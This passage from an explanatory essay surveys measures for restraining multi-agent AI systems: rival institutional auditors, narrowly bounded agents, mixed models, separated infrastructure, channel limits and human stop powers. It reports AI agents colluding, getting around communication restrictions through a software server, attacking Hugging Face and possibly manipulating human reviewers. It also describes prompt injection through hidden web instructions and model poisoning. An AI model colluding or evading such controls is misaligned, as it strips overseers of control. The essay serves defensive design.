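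Evans and colleagues argue that governments will need AI systems with values such as fairness and due process to check the AI systems of companies and other branches of government. For example, a labour department's system could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's system could review a risk assessment by the executive branch. People would keep some of the roles. Without such systems, they think, financial regulators would be using spreadsheets to try to catch collusion between AI-assisted trading platforms.

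Human courts restrict who can fill each role, and remove a judge who has a stake in the case. If copies of one model acted as prosecutor, defender and judge, all three might overlook the same evidence. Values that exist only in a prompt may also be weak, as the written ban on collusion was.

The proposal is more convincing when different organisations deploy the systems. A labour department has its own reasons to expose a discriminatory company, and its officials can replace an auditing system that finds nothing. This is closer to Madison's idea of rival ambitions, though the ambitions belong mostly to the people who run each office.

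Evans and colleagues support their argument with a finding that some reasoning models answer hard questions better by simulating a debate between points of view. This suggests that disagreement can improve an agent's answers, but it doesn't show that one agent would restrain another. They haven't tested the institutions they propose.

### Agents that can do only part of a job

Human conspirators need one another partly because no individual can do everything. Designers could create a similar dependence among AI agents by limiting what each agent can do. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, recommends building systems from agents with deliberately narrow abilities, information, tools and budgets.

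They warn against giving one agent private data, material from untrusted websites and the power to send messages freely. An attacker could hide an instruction on a web page, and the agent might obey it and send out the data. In the payments example, a company could have one agent read invoices, another look up bank details and a third make payments. If the first agent could pass on only a supplier number, an amount and a date, it couldn't pass on a hidden instruction to reveal passwords. It could still pass on a false amount, so the second agent would need separate evidence of what the company had ordered.

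The limits also make agents easier to audit, because an inspector can compare each agent's actions with a short list of what it may do. But permissions don't change a model's weights. Copies with different permissions might combine their abilities if they found a way to communicate, as OpenAI's agents did. Small models trained for a single job would be safer in this respect, since many of them might be unable to plan an attack.

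Hyland and colleagues concede that these systems would do less with the same computing power, and that communication could cancel out the savings from using small models. Some jobs, such as open-ended research, are hard to divide. Useful abilities can also be dangerous, since an agent that plans deliveries well may be good at planning a theft. Finally, somebody has to assign the work, and an agent with enough knowledge and authority to direct all the others would bring back the original danger. Hyland and colleagues suggest dividing that job too, or passing important decisions to humans. Their position paper argues for research into these systems but does not compare their safety with that of a single powerful agent.

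### Simpler measures

A company can make its agents less alike without a constitution or a new market. It could start by mixing models from different developers and limiting each model to at most four of the nine seats on the company's payments committee. Then a model with a hidden fault couldn't win a vote by itself.

Mixing models from different developers protects better against tampering than against accidental mistakes. Someone who poisons one developer's model controls at most four of the nine votes, but the models share many mistakes, so all nine may still misread an unusual invoice. A mixed committee also costs more to run, gives more companies access to the invoices and may include weaker models.

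Separate infrastructure makes it harder for an attacker to take control of the committee. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance each year of breaking into any given cloud account. If all nine agents share one account, the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of capturing the whole committee. If each agent has its own account and the break-ins are independent, the chance that at least one account is compromised rises to 8.6 per cent, but the chance that five or more are compromised is only about one in 80 million. This protection requires different administrators and passwords for each account, which makes maintenance slower and more expensive.

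To address unequal strength, the company could cap the number of instances per owner and give each a fixed computing budget, so that nobody can win a vote or overwhelm the other agents just by spending more. It would need a register of owners to stop people from dividing their agents among several names. AgentCity's limit on how much work one agent can win is vulnerable to similar splitting, because its measure of concentration adds up the squares of the agents' shares. An agent with 60 per cent of the work contributes 0.36, but two agents with 30 per cent each contribute only 0.18 between them, even if they have the same owner. Strict limits could also hinder honest users, who may need many copies for a large, urgent job.

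Restricting communication makes it harder for agents to plan together, as Drexler argued. A population of 1,200 agents has 719,400 pairs, too many for people to watch. Routing every message through one gateway leaves only 1,200 connections to monitor, but makes the gateway a bottleneck and a target. Designers also have to recognise every possible channel, and OpenAI's agents found one in an ordinary software server. Even blocking every channel may not be enough, since the simulated firms divided their market without exchanging a message. Auditors should therefore watch what agents do as well as what they write.

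### Final authority and the speed of judges

Even with all these measures, there will be some disputes that agents can't settle or that people shouldn't trust them to settle. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes spreading power more widely, so that the public, the state, companies and AI systems check one another. For a company's payments committee, the simplest version is to give people outside the committee the power to stop its agents.

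Speed is the main difficulty. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 payments an hour and software flags 1 per cent of them as suspicious. If each one takes a person 15 minutes to examine, the company needs 250 reviewers on duty at all times. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that capable agents might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate their reviewers. Tired reviewers may then approve whatever they see, leaving people only nominally in charge.

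Random audits need fewer people. If auditors check one payment in 1,000 and a fraud gains $100, a penalty of more than $100,000 would make the fraud unprofitable. But this works only if the owner can pay and the auditor can recognise the fraud. Such a large penalty would also be unfair to an owner whose agent had made an honest mistake.

Another solution is to let software pause an action immediately and have a person decide later whether it should go ahead. A program can freeze a suspicious payment within a second, and a person can release it the next day. This works well for payments because a late payment usually does less harm than a stolen one. It is more dangerous in a hospital or a power station, where stopping can hurt people. Companies could require human approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records, and let agents handle routine payments up to a limit.

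People also have to know that something is wrong. Hugging Face cut off its attackers a week before OpenAI realised whose agents they probably were. Human authority therefore depends on good records and alarms, and on giving the people who would suffer from the damage the power to stop agents.

The table matches each measure to the human condition it is meant to replace. "Needs" includes both rival and shared aims, and "bodies" includes rough equality of strength.

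| Measure | Condition it repairs | State |
|---|---|---|
| Agents legislate, software executes, humans judge (Ruan and Zhang) | Bodies, through owners' deposits | Proposed, with small pilots |
| Sealed processors and a digital court (Ruan) | Bodies, through proof of which program ran | Proposed |
| Published rules with rising penalties (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | Needs | Tested in simulation |
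| Controlled markets (Tomašev and colleagues) | Needs, bodies and communication | Proposed |
| Offices with different values and employers (Evans and colleagues) | Needs | Proposed |
| Agents with narrow abilities (Hyland and colleagues) | Bodies and communication | Proposed |
| Mixing models | Needs, through different judgements | Tested in simulation; Ethereum uses a similar mix of ordinary programs |
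| Separating infrastructure | Bodies | Proposed for agents that check one another |
| Limiting copies and computing power | Bodies | Computing budgets in use at OpenAI; caps on copies proposed |
| Restricting channels | Communication | In use at OpenAI, where agents got around it in July 2026 |
| Final human authority | Bodies, through outside force | In use; Hugging Face cut off the attacking agents |
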